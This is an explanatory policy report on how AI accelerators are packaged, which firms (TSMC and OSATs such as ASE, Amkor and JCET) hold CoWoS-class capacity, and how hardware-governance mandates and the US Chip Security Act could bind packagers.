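# Outsourced chip packagers, including Chinese firms, and the coverage of AI chip packaging mandates

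## How AI accelerators are packaged and who does it

AI accelerators are the processors that train and run large AI models. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, and cloud companies such as Google and Amazon design their own. First, a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, builds many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. For AI chips the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan. *台积电扩大AI芯片CoW封装外包，产能瓶颈有望缓解* (许) gives an estimate of about 90% for TSMC's share of the market. Then a packager cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies, joins them to memory and mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board and supplies it with power. Some packagers are foundries or chipmakers. Others are outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips for other firms.

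Policymakers care about AI chip packaging because almost every accelerator must be packaged, and few companies can do the most demanding kind. The US Commerce Department already accepts statements about transistor counts from a list of packagers. A broader packaging mandate would require packagers to attest to, build in, activate or record something for each AI chip. Judging such a rule requires knowing who handles the chip and when.

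### From wafer to working part

Most leading accelerators are packaged with CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a TSMC process. It has been in mass production since about 2013, according to SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate)*. The processor and the surrounding stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit on an interposer, a thin layer with dense wiring that carries signals between the dies. The two main steps are CoW, which attaches the dies to the interposer, and WoS, which attaches the interposer to the substrate, the base of the package.

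| Step | What enters | What leaves | Who may hold the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Finished logic wafer | The same wafer, with a map of good and bad dies | Foundry or OSAT |
| Dicing | Tested wafer | Single logic dies | Usually the firm that does CoW |
| CoW | Good logic dies, HBM stacks, interposer wafer | Modules of logic and memory | TSMC for the most part, some OSATs |
| WoS | Module and substrate | Open package | OSAT or TSMC |
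| Lid | Open package and heat spreader | Closed package | Usually the firm that does WoS |
| Final test | Closed package | Working accelerator | OSAT, foundry or the customer |

A wafer from the foundry holds several dozen large dies, some of which do not work. According to Amkor's *Advanced Package Test Flow* (2017), a primer from the largest American OSAT, automated probers test each die on the full-thickness wafer for function but not for performance. The primer is nine years old, and tests on expensive AI dies probably go further now, but the speed of the whole accelerator, including its memory, can't be measured until it is assembled. Wafer testing therefore provides little of the data needed to apply a rule with a performance threshold.

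Next, a saw or laser cuts the wafer into dies. Packagers use only the dies that passed testing, called known good dies, because one bad die can ruin a package full of costly memory.

CoW is the hard part, and much of the difficulty is in the interposer. *AI Expansion*, a supply-chain study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the steps. The interposer maker lays down copper wiring one layer at a time, using a standard chip fabrication method, then grows copper pillars on top and caps them with solder. Vertical connections run through the silicon, and Amkor notes that nobody can check them until the wafer is thin enough to expose them. Bonding machines then place the logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder. The packager fills the gaps under the dies and cuts the interposer wafer into modules.

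These modules are large. According to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026), TSMC now makes interposers in volume at 5.5 times the reticle size (the largest area a lithography machine can expose in one shot). By geometry, a 300 mm wafer holds only about ten modules of that size. This matters when reading capacity figures, because the industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. TSMC says its yields at this size are above 98%. With losses that small, an honest packager should ship nearly as many good dies as it takes in, so a large gap would need explaining.

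In WoS (often written "oS" in trade sources), the packager solders the module to the substrate, which spreads the module's microscopic contacts out to a spacing that a circuit board can use. The remaining steps are more conventional. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* says that, for Intel's own products, machines seal the space between die and substrate with epoxy, spread a heat-conducting material on the die and press a metal lid on top. Final test follows and, for some parts, a system-level test that runs the device much as a server would.

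### Who holds the part along the way

TSMC can do all of this itself but has outsourced some of the work for years. ASE, SPIL (part of the ASE group) and Amkor have long done WoS under TSMC licenses, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026). Outsourced CoW volumes had stayed small, but in August 2026 the Korean newspaper ETNews reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC had decided to outsource much more CoW work to companies including ASE.

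Testing work also shifts between companies. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, attributes ASE's growth in AI packaging to on-substrate work and wafer probing that TSMC lacks the capacity to do, and expects final test and full-process packaging to follow. Evertiq's *Chinese firms gain ground in 2024 top 10 OSAT ranking* (2025) lists more in-house testing by clients among the reasons for ASE's weak 2024.

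Another route would take TSMC out of packaging altogether. TrendForce cites a June report in the Taiwanese outlet Mirror Daily that ASE and SPIL were building their own CoW lines with backing from customers such as AMD. TSMC would make the wafers and ship them straight to ASE or SPIL, which would do everything else. The sources are again unnamed, but the spending they describe is consistent with the shortage.

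For a rule, the two arrangements differ in who has the records, though they may look identical on the factory floor. When TSMC outsources a step, it is the OSAT's customer and has its own records of what it sent out and got back. Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) covers a deal of this kind, in which TSMC buys packaging and test services from Amkor. When a chip designer hires the OSAT directly, TSMC's records may end at shipment, and only the OSAT and the designer know how many accelerators were produced.

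The packager doesn't own the chips in either case. The customer keeps ownership of the die, and the OSAT bills for the package and the test (Sean 2026, *OSAT, Explained*). A mandate that applied only to companies that sell or export accelerators could therefore miss the packager entirely, so it has to apply to the packaging work itself.

### What makes the packager useful to a rule

A data center cannot use a bare logic die, which has only the small amount of memory on its own silicon and no practical way to draw power or connect to a board. Someone who diverts dies or whole wafers still has to find HBM, substrates and a company willing and able to join them to the dies. A few designs do without HBM or an interposer, which widens the choice of packager, but most leading designs need them.

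The packager also knows how many dies go into each product, which the foundry may not. Chip designers increasingly split a processor into several smaller dies, called chiplets, because shrinking every part of a large chip has become too expensive. Dies from one wafer design can then end up in a product with a single logic die or in one with several. A foundry that only makes the wafer can count the dies it produces, but the firm that does CoW must know how many go into each package, and how many HBM stacks go beside them, in order to assemble it. Where a legal threshold applies to the whole package, as one on total transistors might, the number of dies in the package determines whether the product crosses it.

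A packager needs a die's dimensions, contact layout and test program, but not its circuit design. Anything it attests about what the circuits do will therefore depend largely on what the customer tells it.

### OSATs, foundries and chipmakers

OSATs, the companies most people mean by "packagers," do not lead at the high end. TSMC and Samsung are foundries with their own packaging lines, and Intel is a chipmaker that packages its own processors and now wants to package other companies' chips. *Behind CoWoS (part 2)* (Ho, 2026) describes all three as bringing advanced skills from wafer fabrication into packaging, which used to be the simpler end of the business. Those skills are relevant because silicon interposers are made with wafer fabrication processes.

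The OSATs have comparable processes. Amkor (2018) presented its own interposer packages, including a chip-on-wafer flow, years before the present shortage. ASE's FOCoS family replaces the silicon interposer with layers of fine wiring. Intel's EMIB embeds a small silicon bridge in the substrate and needs no full-size interposer. A mandate whose scope was defined by the terms "interposer" or "CoW" would miss EMIB, so a better definition would refer to joining logic and memory. Below, "CoWoS-class packaging" means CoWoS and the other processes that connect logic and HBM about as densely.

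In flip-chip packaging, by contrast, there is no interposer. A machine places a die face down on a substrate, and an oven melts the solder bumps between them. SemiAnalysis calls it one of the common forms of packaging and says foundries, chipmakers and OSATs all offer it. It is good enough for many processors, but the wiring is far coarser. TrendForce reports that ASE claims about 50 times the connection density of flip-chip for FOCoS, and over 200 times for a version with silicon bridges. These are ASE's figures for its own product, but they help explain why a company with decades of flip-chip experience may still be unable to finish a leading accelerator.

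### The largest OSATs by revenue

The latest global ranking of OSATs covers 2025 (Li, *China claims five places in 2025 global OSAT top 10*), but the table below uses the 2024 ranking because most of the revenue figures for that year are freely available. The 2024 order comes from the market researcher TrendForce. Its release *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025) gives the ten largest firms' total revenue, US$41.56 billion, and ASE's revenue. SemiMedia's *Top 10 OSAT vendors post modest growth in 2024* gives revenue for the next three firms, and SemiMedia's *Chinese OSAT players gain momentum as global packaging market grows 3%* (2025) gives Huatian's. For Powertech, in fifth place, the table shows the revenue range that its rank implies.

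| Rank in 2024 | Company | Home | Revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASE Technology Holding | Taiwan | 18.54 |
| 2 | Amkor | United States | 6.32 |
| 3 | JCET | China | 5.00 |
| 4 | Tongfu Microelectronics | China | 3.32 |
| 5 | Powertech | Taiwan | 2.01 to 3.32 |
| 6 | Huatian | China | 2.01 |

The three largest outsourced packagers kept their order in 2025. 虎嗅网's *全球第三，能力一般* (2026) gives market shares of 26% for ASE, 13% for Amkor and 12.7% for JCET, while 中财网's *长电科技AI先进封装爆发 封测龙头高速成长* (2026) puts JCET's share at 12.2%. Either way, JCET is now close behind Amkor. TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026) puts Amkor's 2025 revenue at US$6.7 billion. Chinese firms took five of the top ten places that year, according to Li.

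Revenue has since risen across the sector. In the second quarter of 2026, ASE's packaging and test segment took in NT$126.1 billion, 36% more than a year earlier, and Powertech took in NT$23.1 billion, up 28%, according to 金融界's *中信证券：全球封测厂Q2收入普遍增长约三成 先进封装量产时间表前移* (2026).

The table does not show which companies can finish accelerators, and ASE's figure overstates its packaging and test business. The group also assembles electronic products, which brought in 39% of its revenue in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026). At the same split, packaging and test would have made up about US$11 billion of its 2024 total. This probably explains why ASE looks three times Amkor's size in the 2024 ranking but only twice its size in the 2025 shares.

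Most packaging revenue does not come from AI. ASE's advanced packaging business brought in NT$50.2 billion in 2025, according to DoNews' *日月光投控：预计先进封测营收 2026 年翻倍增长*, and its share of revenue had just risen from 6% to 13%. 张 (2026), in *净利润增长近八成，长电科技管理层：先进封装产能未来几年仍将紧张*, reports that phones and other communications products accounted for 27.4% of JCET's revenue in the first half of 2026, consumer electronics for 23.2% and cars for 11.1%. Computing accounted for 30.1%, but that category includes much besides accelerators. 虎嗅网 estimates that OSATs collect about 90% of the world's packaging revenue but hold only about 15% of the strictly defined high-end segment.

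A regulator could therefore enroll companies with most of the industry's revenue and still miss much of the CoWoS-class capacity, most notably that of TSMC, which is not an OSAT and appears in none of these rankings. It could also easily enroll too many companies. Chen (2026), in *Charts*, counts 24 listed packaging and test firms in Taiwan alone, with combined revenue of about US$24.1 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Enrolling all of them would create a lot of paperwork, mostly for firms that never handle accelerators.

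### The coverage problem

A packaging mandate binds only the packagers that the government behind it can reach through its own law, through allied governments, or through something the packager needs and cannot buy elsewhere. Dies are easy to ship, so if the rule binds TSMC, ASE and Amkor but not another firm with a working CoWoS-class line, a customer who dislikes the rule can send its wafers to that firm, provided the foundry will release them. A customer whose foundry is also out of reach does not need that permission. Coverage here means the share of accelerators that enrolled packagers finish, and it does not depend on how well those packagers comply.

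## What a mandate could require of a packager

Which packagers a mandate has to enroll depends on what it requires of them. It could require them to attest to what is in each package, build in a security part, activate an identity or key at final test, or record each finished part in a registry. The published proposals give little detail on how any of this would work in a factory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists have written nearly all of this literature, mostly without asking whether engineers can build what they describe. Matching the duties to packaging steps therefore takes some inference from how accelerators are made.

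### Attesting to the contents

An attestation is a signed statement about a part or a batch. It could cover how many logic dies and HBM stacks each package holds, which design the dies belong to and who ordered the work. US export rules already rely on one narrow kind, a packager's statement of transistor counts. Attesting needs almost no new equipment, because a packager already needs a record of which die goes where to run its bonding machines.

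The firm that does CoW knows the dies and memory firsthand. A firm that only does WoS or attaches the lid receives a finished module. It can count side-by-side dies by eye or with an X-ray, but it has to rely on paperwork for the design and transistor count. A rule could enroll only the last packager, provided the CoW firm sends its records with the module. The last packager would then be vouching for records made by another firm, which the rule might not cover.

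A dishonest packager could understate the number of dies, name a front company as the customer or leave out a whole batch. A server maker or laboratory can catch a false die count by opening a few finished accelerators. An omitted batch is harder to find, because the inspector has no part to open. An accelerator runs just as well without an attestation, so the duty has force only where a customs officer, foundry or data center operator turns away parts that lack one.

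### Building in a security part

The best-known proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", between the chip and the outside world. This processor could enforce rules and sign claims about how the owner uses the chip, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the secret keys inside, and an optional version would blow microscopic fuses and leave the chip unusable.

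The enclosure has to hold the chip's memory too. In most leading accelerators the HBM is already in the package, so a special lid might serve as part of the enclosure. But Petrie and colleagues also allow several AI chips to share one enclosure, which sounds more like a box around a circuit board that a server maker would build. The guarantee processor could also go in several places. If it is a die on the interposer, the CoW firm has to place it. If it sits on the substrate next to the module, the WoS firm can place it, and if it sits on the circuit board, no packager is involved. The regulator would have to settle these design choices before it knew which firms to enroll.

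Packagers already own machines that could attach an extra die, although the die would take up scarce space and add another possible point of failure. A sensor-lined enclosure would probably need new processes. Establishing trust is harder than getting the equipment. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors to be secured and monitored to the satisfaction of everyone who relies on these parts. A packager that installs them becomes part of that supply chain, so inspectors would need access to its storeroom and assembly line.

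The packager could omit the required part, fit a dummy or leave a tamper sensor unconnected. An X-ray of sampled packages would show an omission, and a dummy would fail a cryptographic test that requires a genuine key. A packager that the mandate doesn't cover could leave the part out openly. The accelerator would still run unless its designer had designed the logic die to check for the part before starting.

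The idea of adding a security die during assembly dates back to at least 2014, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a program called SHIELD against counterfeit electronic parts. Its goal was a die about a tenth of a millimeter on a side, with an encryption engine and tamper sensors, that a manufacturer could put in a package for less than a cent. The die would have no electrical connection to the chip beside it, so the chip's designer would not have to change anything. But a die like that can only help prove where a part came from, not stop the part from working.

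Some newer designs require nothing of the packager. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter thousands of small security blocks across the logic die, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use less than 1% of an Nvidia H100's 80 billion transistors. The foundry would make the blocks with the rest of the die, so a packager would have nothing to add or leave out. A cheaper approach adapts performance counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined adversary, because firmware can reach the counters.

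None of these designs is ready. Ansari rates on-chip metering of computation, including the flexHEG version, as needing research and development, meaning that it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of flexHEG is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough. If work began now, the mechanisms could be widespread enough between about 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few firms for much longer than that, so by the time most packagers enrolled in a mandate can install the security part, more firms may be able to package accelerators without it.

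Researchers also disagree about how strong the enclosure must be, which affects how much a packager must learn to do. Petrie and colleagues want it to withstand highly motivated states. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open problems. Ansari argues for a lower standard, tamper evidence, modeled on nuclear inspections. Packagers could probably supply a tamper-evident seal much sooner, but a seal is useful only if someone inspects it, and nobody inspects smuggled chips.

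### Activating chips at final test

Chipmakers commonly write permanent settings into a chip during testing. A mandate could build on this practice by requiring the tester to give each accelerator a unique identity and a secret key, which the chip can later use to prove its identity. In a stricter version, the designer ships the dies locked. The test machine reads the chip's identity and sends it to a server run by the designer or a regulator, and the server returns a code that unlocks only that chip.

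The test site needs a secure link to the server and well-protected storage for any keys it handles. If the test site generates the keys, it can copy them, and two accelerators could pass for one. A chip that generates its own key and never reveals the secret half removes most of that risk. A dishonest tester could still unlock a good part, report it as scrap and sell it, so inspectors would need to see the scrap.

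A lock also limits packagers outside the rule, because any that can't obtain the unlock codes can only produce accelerators that don't work, however good their assembly lines are. But the lock has to be built into the die, and a designer that wants to evade the rule will leave it out.

The firm to enroll is whoever runs final test, which may be an OSAT, the foundry or the customer. Final test is a good point for assigning identities to chips, but unlocking them could come later. O'Gara and colleagues discuss offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only while it holds a valid license. A server maker or data center could install the first license after delivery. This seems better for preventing smuggling than unlocking at the factory, since a chip stolen on the way would be useless to the thief.

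### Recording each part in a registry

A chip registry lists individual accelerators, with their identities and whatever else the rule requires, such as the design, the packaging plant and the next holder. Ansari mentions registries only in passing, as part of a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button" on AI computing that also includes caps on computation and offline licensing. The database would be simple, and small by the standards of the chip industry. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. The share has probably grown since, but not enough to make record-keeping impractical.

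The packager would make the first registry entry after final test, when it knows which parts work. A serial number on the lid is cheap but easy to copy or grind off. An identity read from the silicon is better, so a registry works best with activation. The packager could skip entries, reuse numbers or name a false customer. Officials could look for skipped entries by comparing the registry with die shipments.

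Server makers, importers and data centers can add later entries to the registry, and they could open a record for a chip that has none, but they see only the chips that reach them. If someone diverts a pallet from the packager's loading dock, the registry will show a gap only if the packager has already entered those chips.

### Which firms each duty binds

Suppose TSMC joins the dies to the memory, an OSAT mounts the module and closes the package, and the customer runs final test at another site. The OSAT alone could supply an attestation. A requirement to put a security die on the interposer would apply to TSMC. An activation requirement would apply to the test site, which might not belong to a packager.

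| Duty | Step | Who must enroll | Could a later firm do it? | A chip from an unenrolled packager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attest | After CoW or when the package closes | Last packager, using the CoW firm's records | Partly, by opening samples | Works, but has no papers |
| Build in a part | CoW, WoS or lid | Whoever performs that step | Only outside the package | Works, unless the logic die checks for the part |
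| Activate | Final test | Whoever runs the test | Yes, at installation | Stays dead if the designer built in a lock |
| Record | After final test | Last packager or tester | Yes, for chips that reach it | Works, but has no entry |

Enrolling only the last packager could involve more companies than enrolling the one that joins logic and HBM, because more firms can do WoS and attach lids than can do that joining at CoWoS-class density. A regulator that wants a short list of enrolled packagers might attach even the attestation to the joining step, since the firm that does it has the first-hand knowledge, and accept that some of the attested parts will later fail final test.

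### The US Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to passing a chip security law that would require very little of packagers. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The original bill, US Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defined a chip security mechanism as any security mechanism that is physical or enabled by software, firmware or hardware. That definition was broad enough to include a security die or a special enclosure.

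The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July lawmakers were moving to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill, over Beijing's objections. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and cites Bloomberg's report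 that the defense bill could be released within days. As of December 5 the Act is not law, and its final wording may differ from earlier drafts.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a full version from June. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a chip security mechanism for data center AI chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The mechanism has to show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. Any of these would count:

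- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the end user keeps the chips;
- periodic attestations, by a US-headquartered company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which the chip answers a "ping" from a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- other methods that Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that no illegal diversion has taken place.

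Audits need nothing from a packager, and neither do the attestations, which concern who controls the chips after delivery. Pings need a chip that can prove its identity. A packager might help by installing keys at final test, but chips that already have suitable keys would need only software. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him, though not in writing, that the company could implement the Act's measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

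The open-ended last option could include work by packagers, but Huizenga's text does not oblige Commerce to ask for any. Under its rules of construction, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require kill switches, to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply the mechanism requirements to a company that fabricates the chips without also designing them. The text does not define "fabricates", but if packaging counts, Commerce would not have to bind OSATs such as ASE and Amkor. These clauses rule out a mandate from Congress, but they do not expressly forbid Commerce from choosing to go further.

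The clearest possible basis for a packaging duty is a separate power that would let Commerce keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in their manufacture. Packagers could be a source for this registry, although it would cover only chips that go abroad. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record is optional and argues that Congress should make it compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

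Hardware requirements might come later. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, including protection against tampering, and up to two more to require them, so Rehman counts about four years in the worst case. Going by an estimate Ansari cites, that is barely enough time to finish developing the more ambitious designs. Even then, the legal duty would probably fall on the designer or exporter, and the requirement would reach the packager as another specification in a customer's order.

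### Are designers or server makers better placed?

The Act's drafters evidently preferred to regulate designers, exporters and owners, and there is a good case for that. A handful of companies design most leading accelerators. They know what the circuits do and can build in locks and keys, which a packager cannot do. They also know their direct customers, while server makers know which accelerators went into each machine and where they shipped it. A packager knows little about the circuits, the customers or the shipments.

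A packager handles every chip before it can be used, so officials can check the designer's count against the packager's. The designer has a commercial interest in its own sales figures, and a server maker sees only the chips that arrive. The packager isn't fully independent, since the designer may be its largest customer, but the two companies would have to falsify their records consistently to deceive officials. A packaging mandate can also cover designers beyond the government's reach. A foreign company with no presence in the United States or an allied country might ignore a duty on designers, but if it needs an enrolled packager to finish its chips, the packager still has to attest to them or record them.

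The objection seems right about location checks and license locks, and a mandate that gave those jobs to packagers would add cost for little benefit. Packagers are hard to replace, however, for counting finished accelerators and recording what is in them. Those duties are also the cheapest to impose and could start years before any new hardware is ready, but they would not stop a packager outside the rule from making working accelerators.

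## CoWoS-class capacity outside TSMC

A packager that the rule doesn't cover can finish leading accelerators only if it has CoWoS-class lines. TSMC still owns most of them, but its customers want more than it can supply and have been taking orders to ASE, Amkor, Powertech and Intel. Most public figures for monthly wafer capacity come from analysts, or from newspapers quoting unnamed suppliers, rather than from the companies.

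### TSMC's capacity

TSMC's CoWoS capacity has nearly doubled every year for three years, and the company now runs ten advanced packaging plants, according to a Commercial Times report summarized in TrendForce's *ASE’s SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu* (2026). One of these bases is replacing sugarcane fields in Taibao (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). Demand has kept pace, and in July 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

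The estimates in the table come from TrendForce's August reports, its *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025), Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The last is an AI-assisted summary of a Taiwanese news article and deserves the least weight.

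| Date | TSMC wafers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 70,000 | Press report (Mydrivers, via TrendForce) |
| December 2025 | 75,000 to 80,000 | Industry estimate (via TrendForce) |
| August 2026 | 90,000 to 120,000 | Unattributed estimate (Asia Business Daily) |
| End of 2026 | 120,000 to 130,000 | Industry estimate from December 2025 (via TrendForce) |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 to 140,000 | Press report (Mydrivers, via TrendForce) |
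| End of 2026 | 140,000 | Investors' estimate (via TrendForce) |
| End of 2027 | 220,000 | Investors' estimate (via TrendForce) |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report (TechNews, via AsiaAI.FYI) |

The estimates for the end of 2026 differ by up to 20,000 wafers per month, about the total capacity one report expects ASE to have by then. The estimates of growth are closer. The investors' figures imply a 57% rise during 2027, and TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) says TSMC plans to expand by more than 60% by 2027. TrendForce expects the shortage to begin easing only slightly that year.

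Nvidia has reserved 800,000 to 850,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of the total, according to the Mydrivers report. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily over the year from about 75,000 wafers per month to about 135,000, it could process around 1.26 million wafers, and Nvidia's share would be closer to two thirds. That would leave some 400,000 wafers for all other designers, which helps explain why AMD and the cloud companies are looking elsewhere.

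### What TSMC sends out

News reports about CoWoS work moving to OSATs can refer to WoS done for TSMC, CoW done for TSMC, or complete packaging that an OSAT sells directly to a chip designer. When an OSAT does WoS or CoW for TSMC, TSMC still takes the order and decides how much to send out. Only complete packaging lets a designer bypass TSMC's packaging lines, although an OSAT that does CoW for TSMC acquires most of the skill needed to offer it.

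The WoS work is well established. *TSMC outsources part of CoWoS packaging production to OSATs* (Ho and Ke) reports that TSMC outsources part of the process to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, particularly for custom products made in small numbers. An earlier TrendForce article noted that TSMC kept the higher-margin steps.

According to TrendForce, ETNews's August 2026 report on TSMC's CoW outsourcing, which relied on unnamed sources, also said that OSATs were ordering equipment for new lines and that Korean suppliers were in talks to sell machines that cut wafers and interposers and bond the dies. Asia Business Daily reported that the handover had started at the beginning of August and that TSMC had never before let an outside company do CoW. The second claim is probably wrong, since ETNews says that some CoW was already going out in small volumes. TrendForce had also reported in December 2025 that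 TSMC was sending out selected products with simpler wiring layers, and had earlier described SPIL preparing a line in Taichung for production in the third quarter of 2025.

Neither newspaper reports how many wafers are involved. If suppliers were still negotiating equipment orders in August, many of the new machines can't have been running then, so most of the effect on output should come in 2027.

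Outsourcing also makes capacity figures hard to add up. An estimate of TSMC's CoWoS capacity may include wafers that ASE processes for it. ASE's figure may include the same wafers, as well as WoS lines that finish modules another company has already counted. A regulator that adds the published totals will overestimate the industry's output and could count some of it under the wrong firm.

### ASE and SPIL

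ASE has disclosed more about this business than any other OSAT. It groups its most advanced packaging and testing under the name LEAP. Managers expected LEAP to bring in about $3.7 billion in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, according to Statementdog's transcript of the second-quarter investor call, *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Only about $300 million of the 2026 figure comes from "full process" work, ASE's term for doing both CoW and WoS. That is 8% of LEAP, close to the 10% the company gave in its previous year-end call, according to Statementdog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The rest is mostly WoS and testing.

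So ASE's AI business is much larger than its business as an alternative to TSMC. Even the full-process revenue may not all be independent of TSMC. An analyst on the second-quarter call suggested that some of it came from older products that TSMC is leaving to ASE as TSMC moves to newer processes.

Capacity estimates make ASE look bigger than its revenue does. In December 2025 equipment sources told Commercial Times that ASE's CoWoS capacity would reach 20,000 to 25,000 wafers per month "by year-end," more than triple its output at the time. They presumably meant the end of 2026, since a packager could not triple its output in three weeks. The estimate is compatible with the low revenue if most of the capacity arrives late in the year and so earns little in 2026. According to MarketBeat's (2026) summary of the company's first-quarter call, full-process lines were still in tuning and qualification,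 with a meaningful ramp expected mainly in the fourth quarter.

Besides TSMC's processes, ASE can offer its own, including FOCoS and SPIL's FOEB, which embeds small silicon bridges in layers of fine wiring. ASE has said that several customers were considering FOCoS because CoWoS supply was tight, and that progress was possible from the second half of 2026. ASE and SPIL are also working with AMD on another bridge design. According to TrendForce, ASE says its full-process services already support GPUs, CPUs and custom chips. It expects a fully automated line using 310 mm square panels to start mass production in the first quarter of 2027.

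Nearly all of the manufacturing is in Taiwan. SPIL alone has sites in Taichung, Changhua, Hsinchu, Tainan and Yunlin County. The first phase of its Huwei plant in Yunlin opened in September 2025. In August 2026, SPIL broke ground nearby at Douliu on a plant that will do CoWoS work and cost almost NT$100 billion (about US$3.1 billion), but its first phase won't open until 2028. ASE has two factories in California and is preparing to add two more, mainly to help customers with chip design and test development. Tien Wu, ASE's chief operating officer, told investors that the company would build automated production lines in Taiwan first and move them abroad once they ran efficiently.

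ASE plans to spend $10.5 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. About 70% of the $6.5 billion for equipment is for leading-edge work. Its customers include Nvidia and AMD, and brokers quoted in SETN's *CoWoS+TPU爆發！「這封測大廠」吃下台積電外溢訂單 目標價上看800元* (2026) expect it to gain from orders for Google's AI chips (TPUs) and from TSMC's overflow.

On November 23, 2026, DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* forecast that ASE and SPIL would pass Amkor in "CoWoS-like" capacity for the first time in 2027. This implies that Amkor is ahead now, which is hard to reconcile with the equipment sources unless Amkor also has at least 20,000 wafers per month. More likely, the two estimates count different production lines, or one is a yearly average and the other a year-end peak.

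DIGITIMES attributes the growth mainly to server CPUs, the general-purpose processors in data centers. TSMC gives AI accelerators priority on its full CoWoS lines, so CPU orders go to the OSATs. Much of the new OSAT capacity will therefore not make accelerators, at least at first. An OSAT could probably adapt a line that joins CPU dies this densely to handle HBM, though a customer would want to qualify it first. A regulator's list of packagers based only on who makes accelerators today would miss CPU lines that could switch to making them.

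### Amkor

Amkor already packages data center processors and networking chips for Nvidia, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026). In July 2026 the two companies signed a multi-year, $1.5 billion agreement to develop packaging and testing for future AI systems. *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia will pay some money in advance to support Amkor's US capacity. The size of the advance is unclear, but Nvidia probably agreed to it because it expects capacity to stay scarce.

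Amkor's other large commitment is a ten-year packaging and test deal with TSMC in Arizona, announced in June 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026). A joint release from TSMC (2024) and Amkor had described the planned services as "turnkey," which normally means one supplier handles the whole job. If that still holds, Amkor would do both CoW and WoS at the same site, with TSMC as the customer. That would go beyond the WoS work Amkor has done for years, but it wouldn't by itself make Amkor an independent source of accelerators, whereas the Nvidia agreement could, because Nvidia is paying Amkor directly.

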